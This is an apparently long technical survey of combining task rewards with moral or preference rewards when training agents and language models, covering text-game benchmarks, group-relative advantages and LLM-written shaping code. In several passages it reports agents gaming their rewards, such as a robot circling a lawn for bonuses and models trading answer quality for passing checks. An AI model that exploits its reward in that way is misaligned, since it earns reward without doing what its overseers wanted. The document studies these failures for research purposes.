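In the first two worlds, every agent learned to earn the maximum task reward. The superhero trained on the task reward alone preferred the violent route, while those trained on either combined reward almost always took the peaceful one. The superhero trained with policy shaping preferred the peaceful route less consistently. In the post office, clerks trained on the combined rewards almost never helped anyone. The clerk trained with policy shaping helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed.

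Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the failure to a normative reward too small to make up for the lost forms. The formulas suggest a more basic reason. Helping a customer earns no task reward, and multiplying zero by any degree of approval gives zero. Multiplying the two rewards can change which of two rewarded routes earns more, as in the bank robbery, but it can't reward kindness that earns no task reward, whereas adding them could.

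The policy-shaping formula also has a flaw. As printed, it can make an approved action less likely, because it multiplies the agent's raw score by the approval, and raw scores can be negative. For example, an approval of 2 turns a score of −1 into −2.

The evidence about conduct is also weaker than it appears. No people rated the agents' behaviour. Instead, the researchers counted "normative" actions using their own labels. Their definition covers every action that is neither necessary for the task nor a cause of failure, which in the playground would include making fun of others. The classifier was also unreliable in these worlds. On average, it scored making fun of others as more acceptable than unacceptable, and walking south as more unacceptable than acceptable. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and with one set the superhero no longer clearly preferred the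 peaceful route.

### Twenty-five games and an artificial conscience

Hendrycks and colleagues moved the problem to much larger worlds. For their Jiminy Cricket benchmark, a team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventures of the 1980s. They marked each morally significant event as good or bad and as affecting the player or others, and rated its severity from 1 to 3. An agent's Immorality score is the total severity of its bad actions towards others in one episode. The labels are only for evaluation, so the agent needs some other source of moral knowledge.

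That source was RoBERTa, a language model trained on short everyday situations labelled as right or wrong. It read each proposed action as a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp." If its score $f$ for immorality exceeded a threshold $\tau$, the program lowered the estimated value of the action:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(a) > \tau\big]$$

Here $c$ is the current situation, the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the size of the deduction, not a discount factor. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 10, which effectively banned the action. For comparison, they tried reward shaping with a penalty of 0.5 for each immoral action. The "perfect labels" in the table come from the benchmark itself.

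| Method | Immorality | Share of the available score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, RoBERTa | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, RoBERTa | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward shaping, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with RoBERTa reduced Immorality by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its results. About half of the reduction comes from two of the 25 games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Immorality was also lower throughout training.

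Policy shaping deducted 10 from an action's value, 20 times the penalty of 0.5 used in reward shaping, so the table doesn't show that policy shaping is inherently better. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that reward shaping has the advantage that the judgment can take account of an action's consequences, although RoBERTa's judgments were based only on the wording of the command.

The results also depended on what RoBERTa was trained to judge. When a version trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is replaced the one trained to judge right and wrong, Immorality rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but the score for the most severe acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040.

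The conscience barely reduced task performance, but these agents earned less than 4% of the available points. Even the agent with the RoBERTa conscience caused nearly four times as much harm per percentage point of progress as the expert walkthroughs did. Much of its harm was therefore probably aimless, and an agent can avoid aimless harm without losing points. But about one in six of the actions that earn points is immoral, so a near-total ban on immoral actions could lower a capable agent's score much more than it lowered the scores of these weak agents.

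### Removing bad options before training

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used a stronger judge, Delphi, on the same games. Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. Consulting it at every step would have been too slow, so the researchers used it before reinforcement learning began.

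In their agent, GALAD, a small language model trained on records of earlier games suggests actions. Delphi estimated the probability that each recorded action was bad, and the researchers weighted the example by one minus that probability. A theft assigned a 90% probability of being bad therefore counts a tenth as much in training as an action assigned a probability of zero. The trained model suggests fewer thefts, and the agent learns which suggestions to follow from the task reward alone.

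GALAD's average harm score was 1.26, 15% lower than the 1.48 of Hendrycks and colleagues' policy-shaping agent. The 25% reduction in the paper's abstract refers to harm per unit of progress. GALAD completed 3.76% of the games on average, compared with 3.39% for the policy-shaping agent. These harm scores include harm to the agent itself and don't account for severity, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

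Adding more moral guidance during training made GALAD worse. With policy shaping, harm rose to 1.33 and completion fell to 3.54%. With reward shaping, harm rose to 1.53 and completion fell by about a third, to 2.45%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that pursuing two objectives at once makes learning harder. But the added guidance came from a much smaller version of Delphi, so poorer judgments may partly explain the decline.

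They also had five crowd workers read each of 210 scenes from the games, along with the 15 preceding turns, to check the benchmark's labels. The workers considered 81% of the scenes morally significant. They agreed with the label of good or bad 67% of the time, with that label and the affected party 50% of the time, and with all three parts of the label, including severity, only 24% of the time. The scenes came from an agent that already knew how to play, so this study tests the labels, not GALAD's conduct. Because the labels are so uncertain, a small difference such as 1.26 against 1.33 means little.

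### Steering a finished agent

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels record deception, killing, stealing and other violations, as well as attempts to gain power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, November 2025) used ten of the games to test policy shaping on agents that had finished training.

They first trained an agent on each game's points alone. They then trained a separate classifier for each type of behaviour, using other games, and combined its preferences with the agent's:

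$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent follows only its training, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the classifier. If the parcel robot's two probabilities for taking the short cut are 0.8 and 0.1, $\alpha = 0.5$ averages them to 0.45.

With averaging, the classifier can't rule out an action by itself. Even if it gave the short cut a probability of zero, the robot would still take the short cut 40% of the time, whereas under the multiplication rule it never would.

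The table gives points as a percentage of those available. Violations are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. In the rows for test-time steering, each of the last two columns gives results for agents steered away from that column's behaviour, and total violations are averaged over agents that each avoided one behaviour.

| Agent | Points | Total violations | Killing | Deception |
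|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Game points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 162.2 | 141.8 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 105.7 | 102.3 | 98.4 |
| Steered at test time, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 19.2 | 106.0 | 104.0 | 92.5 |
| Steered at test time, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100.1 | 101.0 | 78.9 |
| Steered at test time, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 94.7 | 50.4 | 64.6 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise the 62-point fall in violations at $\alpha = 0.5$. At that setting, the agent also lost nearly half its points and still committed as many violations as an agent choosing at random. The agent trained with a conscience, which used a deduction like the one in Jiminy Cricket, made a better trade-off overall. It had about the same total violations as the steered agent at $\alpha = 0.2$ but kept 27.7 points instead of 19.2.

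Much of the loss in points probably comes from how the method steers the agent. A classifier for killing provides little basis for choosing among harmless actions, so giving it more influence makes the agent's other choices more random. At $\alpha = 1$, the agent earned no more points than one choosing at random. Steering only when the classifier detects a likely violation might avoid much of this loss.

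The classifiers also raised many false alarms. The one for killing caught 94% of the choices that involved killing, but its other published scores imply that only about one in nine of the choices it flagged involved killing. The classifier for unfair treatment was right only 67% of the time. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant across the ten games.

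Test-time steering lets an operator control particular behaviours without retraining. An operator who cares most about deception can reduce its score to 78.9, well below the 98.4 of the agent with a general conscience. But steering can also increase deception. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it raised the score of the agents with a conscience from 98.4 to 162.1, higher than that of agents trained only on points. Anyone who can change $\alpha$ can therefore override a norm that is supposed to bind the operator.

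### Five moral theories from one language model

These judges were all models trained specially to classify behaviour, but a general language model can also supply the moral reward from a prompt, and different prompts can apply different views of morality. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, used GPT-4o-mini in a system called AMULED. They wrote five prompts, each with a different basis for judgement: consequences, duties, virtues, care for others or social justice. With each prompt, the model received a description of the situation and assigned a degree of belief to each available action.

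Combining moral theories brings back the problem of rewards on different scales, which *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) lists among the technical complications. AMULED avoids this problem by representing each theory's beliefs as a distribution over the same actions. But these beliefs don't reflect how much is at stake. A theory could give 0.9 to the better action whether the alternative is a rude remark or a death.

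AMULED gives less weight to theories that disagree with the rest, then combines the beliefs by Dempster's rule, a method for merging evidence. When each belief concerns a single action, the rule multiplies the beliefs and rescales them, as in the formula for policy shaping. If all five theories give one of two actions a belief of 0.6, the result is

$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 0.88$$

As with repeated answers from one language model, the extra confidence is justified only if the errors are independent. All five opinions come from GPT-4o-mini, so their errors may not be.

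The combined belief becomes the preference reward. Dubey and colleagues first train an agent on the task, then fine-tune a copy of it with

$$r = f(\mathbf{B}) - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{feedback}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $f(\mathbf{B})$ is the combined belief and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new action probabilities depart from the old ones. The task reward has disappeared, and resemblance to the original agent takes its place. The number $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ therefore sets a price on changing habits, not on losing task performance. If the original agent was equally unlikely to make two lane changes, the penalty treats them alike, even if one is harmless and the other causes a crash.

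Dubey and colleagues tested the system in two simulations. In the first, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. AMULED handled the babies almost perfectly but didn't always find an ideal path to the milk, and a simple handwritten reward of +1 and −1 worked best. GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and wrote that waking it would be wrong, but still chose to go right, even though going up would also have brought the robot closer to the milk.

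In the second simulation, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. A handwritten reward of 400 per rescue and 20 for staying in lane produced the most rescues, but also excessive lane changes and collisions. The AMULED agent rescued fewer people and kept more of its driving ability, though it still collided more often than the original agent. This is some evidence that staying close to a trained policy limits the damage from a moral reward, but a smaller handwritten reward for rescues might have done the same.

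The agents' behaviour also shows how loosely a prompt represents a moral theory. Under the consequentialist prompt, which should favour the best outcome, agents stayed in lane more and made fewer rescues than under the prompts for the other theories. As in the earlier projects, no people judged the agents' conduct, and the "human feedback" used for comparison came from simulated people who followed fixed rules.

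*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single moral reward can also hide the trade-offs inside it. Someone who sees only the combined belief can't tell whether the theories agreed or one outweighed the others. If the penalty for theft is finite, a large enough gain can also outweigh it. Designers who find this unacceptable can use strict priorities instead. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets stakeholders rank whole moral theories this way, with ties allowed.

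### Whose norms the judge applies

Any model that judges behaviour has learned its norms from particular people. Al Nahian and colleagues describe the norms in their comic strip as Western, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that both Delphi's training data and the games lean heavily towards Western norms. A general language model is trained on more sources, but nobody chose the mix of norms it learned. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their model's beliefs may be biased, and suggest that some societies would give more weight to care and others to rules.

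One reply is that a community could replace the judge in Al Nahian and colleagues' design by training a classifier on its own stories, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They concede that suitable collections of text are rare. *MoralReason* (2025) suggests another route for agents that are themselves language models, which is to train them to reason from utilitarian, duty-based or virtue ethics. Either way, someone has to choose the stories or the theory, and people affected by the agent's decisions may disagree with that choice.

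Another reply is to include several moral traditions. Hendrycks and colleagues marked an event if at least one of five traditions considered it significant, and AMULED lets users select which theories to include. This makes the system less likely to overlook a concern, but the weights and the rule for combining them still determine what happens when the traditions conflict, as they did for the clauses of a manager's instruction.

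Developers can also test a judge before relying on it. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues surveyed language models on hundreds of moral scenarios, including 680 highly ambiguous ones, and measured how certain and consistent the models' choices were. Such a survey can reveal a model's leanings, but a consistent model isn't necessarily right. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a small Gemma model on its own verdicts about moral arguments and concluded that training can improve consistency without improving moral judgment.

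The best reply is that leaving out the judge isn't neutral either. A game that awards points for theft in effect treats theft as acceptable, and an agent trained on those points learns to act accordingly. This argument is strongest for killing and stealing, which most moral traditions condemn in ordinary cases. It is much weaker for a model that decides whether a clerk should stop stamping forms to help a customer, because reasonable people disagree about both the norm and how much task reward an agent should give up to follow it.

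## When the agent is itself a language model

Developers also train language models with a task reward and a preference reward. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer is the action. For a programming question, the task reward can come from a *check*, such as running the answer's code against tests. The preference reward is the score that a second language model, the judge, gives the answer for a quality that tests can't measure, such as clarity or harmlessness.

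Many of these systems use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The trainer samples several answers to the same prompt and turns each answer's reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences in reward within the group affect training, so the rule for combining the two rewards determines which answers the model learns to give.

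### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model writes four answers to a programming question. Each answer gets 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and a judge scores its clarity from 1 to 10. The table shows each answer's total under four rules, with the winner in bold.

| Answer | Tests | Clarity | Raw sum | Normalised, then added | Saturating transform | Clarity counts only after a pass |
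|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.23 | −2.60 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 | **1.18** | **−0.79** | **7** |
| C | 0 | 9 | **9** | 0.40 | −0.99 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.81 | −4.02 | 0 |

C has the highest raw sum, even though its code doesn't work, because it is very clear and a pass adds only as much as one point of clarity. C's advantage is 1.13 and A's is −0.48, so training makes a broken answer more likely and a working one less likely. If the designer divided the clarity scores by ten, B would have the highest sum instead.

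### Normalising each reward first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the GRPO formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. In the example, a pass becomes 0.87 and a fail −0.87, and the clarity scores become −0.63, 0.32, 1.26 and −0.95. B now has the highest total, although C still scores higher than A.

With normalising, designers no longer have to match the scales by hand, but the trade-off weight changes from prompt to prompt with the spread of the scores, without anyone choosing it. In this group, the gap between a pass and a fail is 1.73 standard deviations of clarity, or about 5.5 points. If the judge had given clarity scores of 4.8, 5.1, 5.4 and 4.7, the normalised scores would be exactly the same, but a pass would be worth only about half a point.

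Liu and colleagues have a different reason for normalising each reward before adding them. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first answer earns neither. Adding the rewards before normalising gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer earns one reward or both. Normalising first gives the same advantages if it earns one, but −1.41 and 1.41 if it earns both, so an answer that earns both is reinforced more strongly.

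Another example from Liu and colleagues doesn't work. Three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. They say their method gives non-zero advantages here. But each reward is one minus the other, so with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel and the advantages are still zero.

Rewards that rise and fall together cause a further problem, because the part they share counts once for each reward. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, remove this overlap before applying the weights. Their correction can turn a weight negative. With two rewards weighted $a$ and $b$, where $a > b$, it trains the model to lower the second reward whenever their correlation exceeds

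$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a maths experiment with two nearly identical rewards, the reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In a tool-use experiment with three rewards, the correction raised the average training reward by 3.8% over Liu and colleagues' method but didn't improve accuracy on new questions. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects to the whole approach because normalising rewards and then adding them still weights them implicitly, and conflicting aims can still interfere with each other.

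### Limiting how much one score can make up for another

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, pass each reward through a function that flattens out at the top:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of an answer that is good enough on quality $i$. The table uses references of 0.5 for the tests and 5 for clarity. Raising clarity from 3 to 6 adds 1.81 to the total, but raising it from 6 to 9 adds only 0.30. C's extra clarity therefore no longer makes up for its failed tests, and B has the highest total. Because no term can be above zero, the total cannot exceed its lowest term.

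Wang and colleagues derive the formula from probabilities, for rewards learned from comparisons. For such rewards, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. If the judgments on different qualities are independent for a given answer, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that the answer is good in every respect. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but after the transform, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

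C loses only narrowly in the table because a failed test still leaves the code with an assumed 38% chance of working. If the designer trusts the tests and gives failing code a 1% chance and passing code a 99% chance, C drops to −4.62, well below A's −2.14. The designer still decides how much a failure lowers the score, by choosing how far to trust the tests.

### Paying for quality only after a pass

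In the last column, clarity counts only if the code passes, so no clarity score can lift a failing answer above a passing one. The rule can still lower the overall pass rate. Suppose one style of answer always passes and scores 3 for clarity, for an average reward of 4, while another passes half the time and scores 9 for clarity, for an average of 5. If the model has to settle on one style, it earns more with the second.

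Keeping the judged part small limits this loss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use

$$r = c\,\big[1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(q)\big]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $q$ is a reward model's score for the reasoning, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Every correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1. This implies a floor on task performance. If the best achievable pass rate is $P$, a policy that reaches it earns at least $0.8P$. No policy can earn more than its own pass rate, so the policy that earns the most must pass at least $0.8P$ of the time. The judged reward can therefore cost at most a fifth of the passes, and the designer sets that limit by choosing $\alpha$.

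Zhang and colleagues also present a theorem that their reward preserves the set of optimal policies, but the main text states it too strongly. A and B both pass, so either is optimal if only the tests count, but only B is optimal once clarity affects the reward. A weaker claim holds. If the model can choose any answer to each prompt, every policy optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for the check. The judged reward then determines which correct answers are optimal, whereas potential-based shaping would leave A and B tied.

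When every answer in a group fails a strict gate, the model learns nothing from that group, and the checker may have rejected some of those answers by mistake. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on maths problems whose answers are hard to verify. One rule-based checker recognised only 38.6% of the correct answers. A reward model with a low threshold recognised 91.7%, but it also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones.

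The reward model therefore ranks answers within two separate bands. Failing answers earn between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and passing answers earn between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, D earns −0.1, C 0.1, A 0.9 and B 1.1. Passing answers always score higher than failing ones as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. On hard-to-verify problems, a model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for one trained with the checker alone and 54.6 for one trained with the reward model alone. These scores measure correctness, not the quality of the writing. The bands do little to limit the reward model's influence when every answer to a prompt fails. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches even a narrow band into full-sized advantages, so the reward model alone determines the training on that prompt.

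### Experiments that measured both aims

Few studies measure how training affects the qualities it didn't target. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, found such measurements in only 15 of 124 studies. It describes one experiment in which a reward for quality alone produced safer code that worked less often.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured both aims on requests with checkable constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. A program checked the constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over five model settings.

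| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Checks only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Checks plus a likelihood bonus | 34.64% | 4.59 |

The bonus in the last row uses a frozen copy of the original model, rather than a judge, to measure how likely the answer would be if the request had no constraints. An answer that meets at least one constraint gets an extra 0.1 if this likelihood falls between those of two answers by the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. An answer above that range gets no bonus, because repetitive text is also very likely. The bonus restored quality to its original level, but compliance was about 10 points lower than with checks alone.

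Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the 0.1 bonus when a judge's score was above a threshold, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Tülu 3 then satisfied 26.89% of the constraints and scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 29.78% and 5.23 with the likelihood bonus. Qwen3-4B satisfied 41.00% and scored 5.32 with the judge, compared with 43.33% and 4.95 with the likelihood bonus. Both models therefore scored higher for quality but satisfied fewer constraints with the judge, although the drop in compliance for Qwen3-4B is about the same size as the variation between runs. The quality comparison also favours the judge, because the training reward and the final rating used the same grading prompt.

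*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar correction for a company's own model. The correction penalises answers that meet the constraints but get a lower reward-model score than a stronger model's answer to the same prompt. This version gave the most consistent gains on a test of checkable instructions, which doesn't measure answer quality.

Liu and colleagues' maths experiments show the same kind of conflict with two checked rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition.

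| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Add, then normalise | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalise, then add | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Normalise, then add, with brevity rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Accuracy fell as the answers got shorter, until the researchers rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5 had barely any effect, because brevity was much easier to learn than accuracy. A stated weight can therefore be a poor guide to the trade-off a model learns to make.

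In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding the reasoning reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning and from 20.4% to 24.2% on maths, compared with training on the check alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 also preferred the reasoning of the models trained with the extra reward. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had also supplied the comparisons behind that reward, so its preference isn't independent evidence of quality.

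### Rewards from written rubrics

A *rubric* splits the judge's task into yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an answer by adding the weights of the good features it has and the bad features it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for explaining the method, 2 for mentioning its limits and −5 for an insult. A blank answer earns 5 out of 10, or 0.5, because it contains no insult. A check on the final answer can correct for this only if it has enough weight.

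*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, combines a rubric score with a check of the final answer. If the check has less than half the weight, a wrong answer that meets every criterion earns more than a right answer that meets none. A separate rule cancels both kinds of credit when the judge confirms a serious mistake listed in the rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge meaningfully changes the trained model, even when the rubric stays the same.

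### One model for several trade-offs

A developer who fixes the weights before training has to train again for every new trade-off. The developer can instead put the weights in the prompt, as Lee and colleagues did with percentages such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". They needed 101.94 GPU hours to train a separate model for each of eleven weightings, but 8.95 to train one model that takes the weights from its prompt. In tests on conversations, the single model matched or beat the separate ones.

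The developer still has to decide which weightings to train the model on. Lee and colleagues found that sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a much narrower range of behaviour. Their method therefore shifts sampling during training towards the weightings where the model's reward is currently lowest. A low reward can also mean that a trade-off is inherently hard, so some of this extra training may achieve little.

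In one of their published examples, a user asked the model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed some. With equal weights, it also told the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The user can change the weights for each question. But learned reward models supplied all the scores, so the experiments don't show how a model would trade off a judged quality against a check such as passing tests.

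A stated weight may also fail to produce the balance a user expects. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, demonstrate this with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. Agents trained on a weighted sum concentrated on one resource instead of following the weights, much as a small bonus sent all the calls to one group of mothers. He and colleagues add a penalty when the average rewards $\bar{R}$ are too far from the requested weights $p$:

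$$\max\big\{0,\; \text{MSE}(\bar{R}, p) - \phi\big\}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\phi$ is the error they allow. With this penalty, a single agent followed the requested proportions closely.

The penalty can also count against good performance. If a user asks for equal weights of 0.5, average rewards of 0.9 on both aims have an error of 0.16, while rewards of 0.5 on both have no error, even though they are worse on both aims. The objective also includes the weighted sum, which favors the higher rewards, so the outcome depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the algorithm balances the two terms.

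### A bonus learned from other tasks

Chu trains a small network to compute the preference bonus before the main training begins, an approach called *meta-learning*. The network takes numerical summaries of the prompt and the answer and outputs one number, $\Phi(x,y)$. It learns from preferred and rejected answers across 64 auxiliary tasks, then stays fixed while the main training adds $0.3\,\Phi(x,y)$ to the ordinary reward.

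Chu cites the theorem on potential-based shaping, but the network's design does not ensure that the bonus has that form. Instead, a "conservation loss" penalises the network for deviating from a sum of token-by-token potential terms. Chu acknowledges that the theorem's guarantee is exact only when this loss is zero.

Chu's reported loss of 0.0034 is no evidence that the best policy stays the same. Even a loss of zero wouldn't be, because Chu doesn't set the potential of finished answers to zero. Without that condition and without discounting, any bonus $\Phi(x,y)$ has the required form, since the potential can equal the bonus for the finished answer and 0 for everything before it. In principle, the penalty therefore rules out no bonus, including one that changes which answer is best. For example, if two answers have ordinary rewards of 2.0 and 1.9 and bonuses of 0 and 1, the second answer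 overtakes the first.

The bonus improved results on both kinds of measure. Along with the higher win rate from an AI judge, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 44.5% to 53.4%, and success on checkable instructions rose from 74.8% to 81.2%. The ordinary reward was a model of people's preferences, so the experiment had no test-based task reward for the bonus to override. A developer who adds such a bonus to a test-based reward could limit the damage by keeping the bonus small and giving it only to answers that pass the tests.

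## Whether the trained agent serves both aims

Even with a sensible rule for combining the two rewards, the trained agent may serve only one aim, or neither. Suppose the parcel robot's owner asks it to keep off the flowers unless a parcel is urgent, and after training it tramples them while delivering a non-urgent parcel. The right repair depends on which step went wrong between the owner's request and the end of training.

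### Four ways to fail

The language model can misinterpret the preference. If it treats every first-class parcel as urgent, it may write bug-free code for a rule the owner never intended.

The language model can also interpret the owner's preference correctly but write a reward that doesn't reflect it. For example, a penalty of 2 for stepping on the flowers is too small to make the detour earn more reward than walking through them.

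The agent can exploit a reward that ranks ordinary trips correctly. Suppose the model writes a bonus of 2 for every step off the flowers. The detour then earns 15.3 and the shortcut 11.7, so the reward ranks them as the owner wants. But a robot that circles the lawn forever earns 20 without ever delivering the parcel.

Finally, training may never reach the intended policy. A penalty of 3 is large enough, but a robot that finds the shortcut early may finish training before it has properly tried the detour.

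The owner can tell these failures apart with three comparisons. They need recordings of a few trips, including one in which they steer the robot along the route they want.

1. The owner describes the trips to the language model and asks which ones follow the instruction. If its answer differs from the owner's, it has misread the preference.
2. A program calculates the shaped return of each recorded trip. If a trip the owner dislikes earns more than the intended one, the reward misstates the preference.
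3. The program does the same for the trained robot's own trips. If they earn more than the intended trip, the robot is exploiting the reward. If they earn less, training has fallen short.

The order of the steps matters because a misread preference makes the later comparisons meaningless. The model's answer in step 1 may also differ from the interpretation it used when it wrote the code. Whether a fault is classified as a misstated reward or an exploited one depends on which trips the owner thought to record. For example, with a recording of a robot circling the lawn, step 2 would have exposed the faulty bonus before training.

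Published results rarely include enough detail for such a test. VORTEX, for example, overshot its 50% coverage target, and the cause could have been a misreading or oversized bonuses.

### An audit of generated reward code

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026) examined what goes wrong in the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote shaping functions for nine grid puzzles and four simulated movement tasks, and the researchers trained agents with these functions. The table gives success rates for four of the puzzles, averaged over ten training runs. "After repair" means Haiku could revise its function up to three times.

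| Puzzle | No shaping | One attempt | After repair | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |

One common mistake was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards for routine steps add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting these rewards and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The other common mistake was misreading the interface, for instance by using the wrong number for an action or relying on information that the environment didn't supply. Bonuses too small to have any effect were rarer.

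To guide the repairs, an agent trained for 500 episodes on the new function, and a program checked the results. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the program warned Haiku of possible reward hacking. If the average shaped reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. Haiku then revised the code.

The gains on DoorKey and KeyCorridor may not be due to repair alone, because the repair prompts also contained general advice about common mistakes, which the one-attempt prompt lacked. The researchers therefore ran a stricter comparison with three language models. Both conditions started from the same function, and both prompts contained the advice and a full description of the interface. Across six pairings of model and puzzle, repair changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage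 points, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Claude Opus 5 had the largest gain, from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor. Results varied widely between runs, so ten runs per pairing may have been too few to detect real improvements. A designer can get much of the benefit with less effort by describing the interface fully and listing the known mistakes in the first prompt. With a full description, none of the functions in this comparison used a missing field or an invalid action.

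The automatic warnings could also do harm. In a small rerun with three training runs per setting, turning off the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The simulated running and hopping tasks had no success signal, so the program warned of reward hacking every time, and Haiku removed reward terms that had been helping.

A preference would make such warnings harder to interpret, because an agent can also earn a high shaped reward while doing worse on the task when it rightly favors the preference. Unless the designer measures preference satisfaction separately, the program can't distinguish a trade-off the owner wanted from a fault in the code.

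The audit measured only task success and involved no human preferences, so it can't show whether a language model understands what people want. But on LavaGap, code meant to help the agent lowered its success rate by 26 points. If task performance falls after a designer adds a preference reward, part of the fall may therefore come from bad code rather than from the preference. Training a second agent on a carefully handwritten reward for the same preference would help separate the effect of the code from the effect of the preference.

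Testing several generated functions would also help, because a result from only one may be mostly luck. The researchers trained agents on every combination of five functions and five random seeds. On DoorKey, differences between the functions Haiku had written accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%.

### How often agents exploit their rewards

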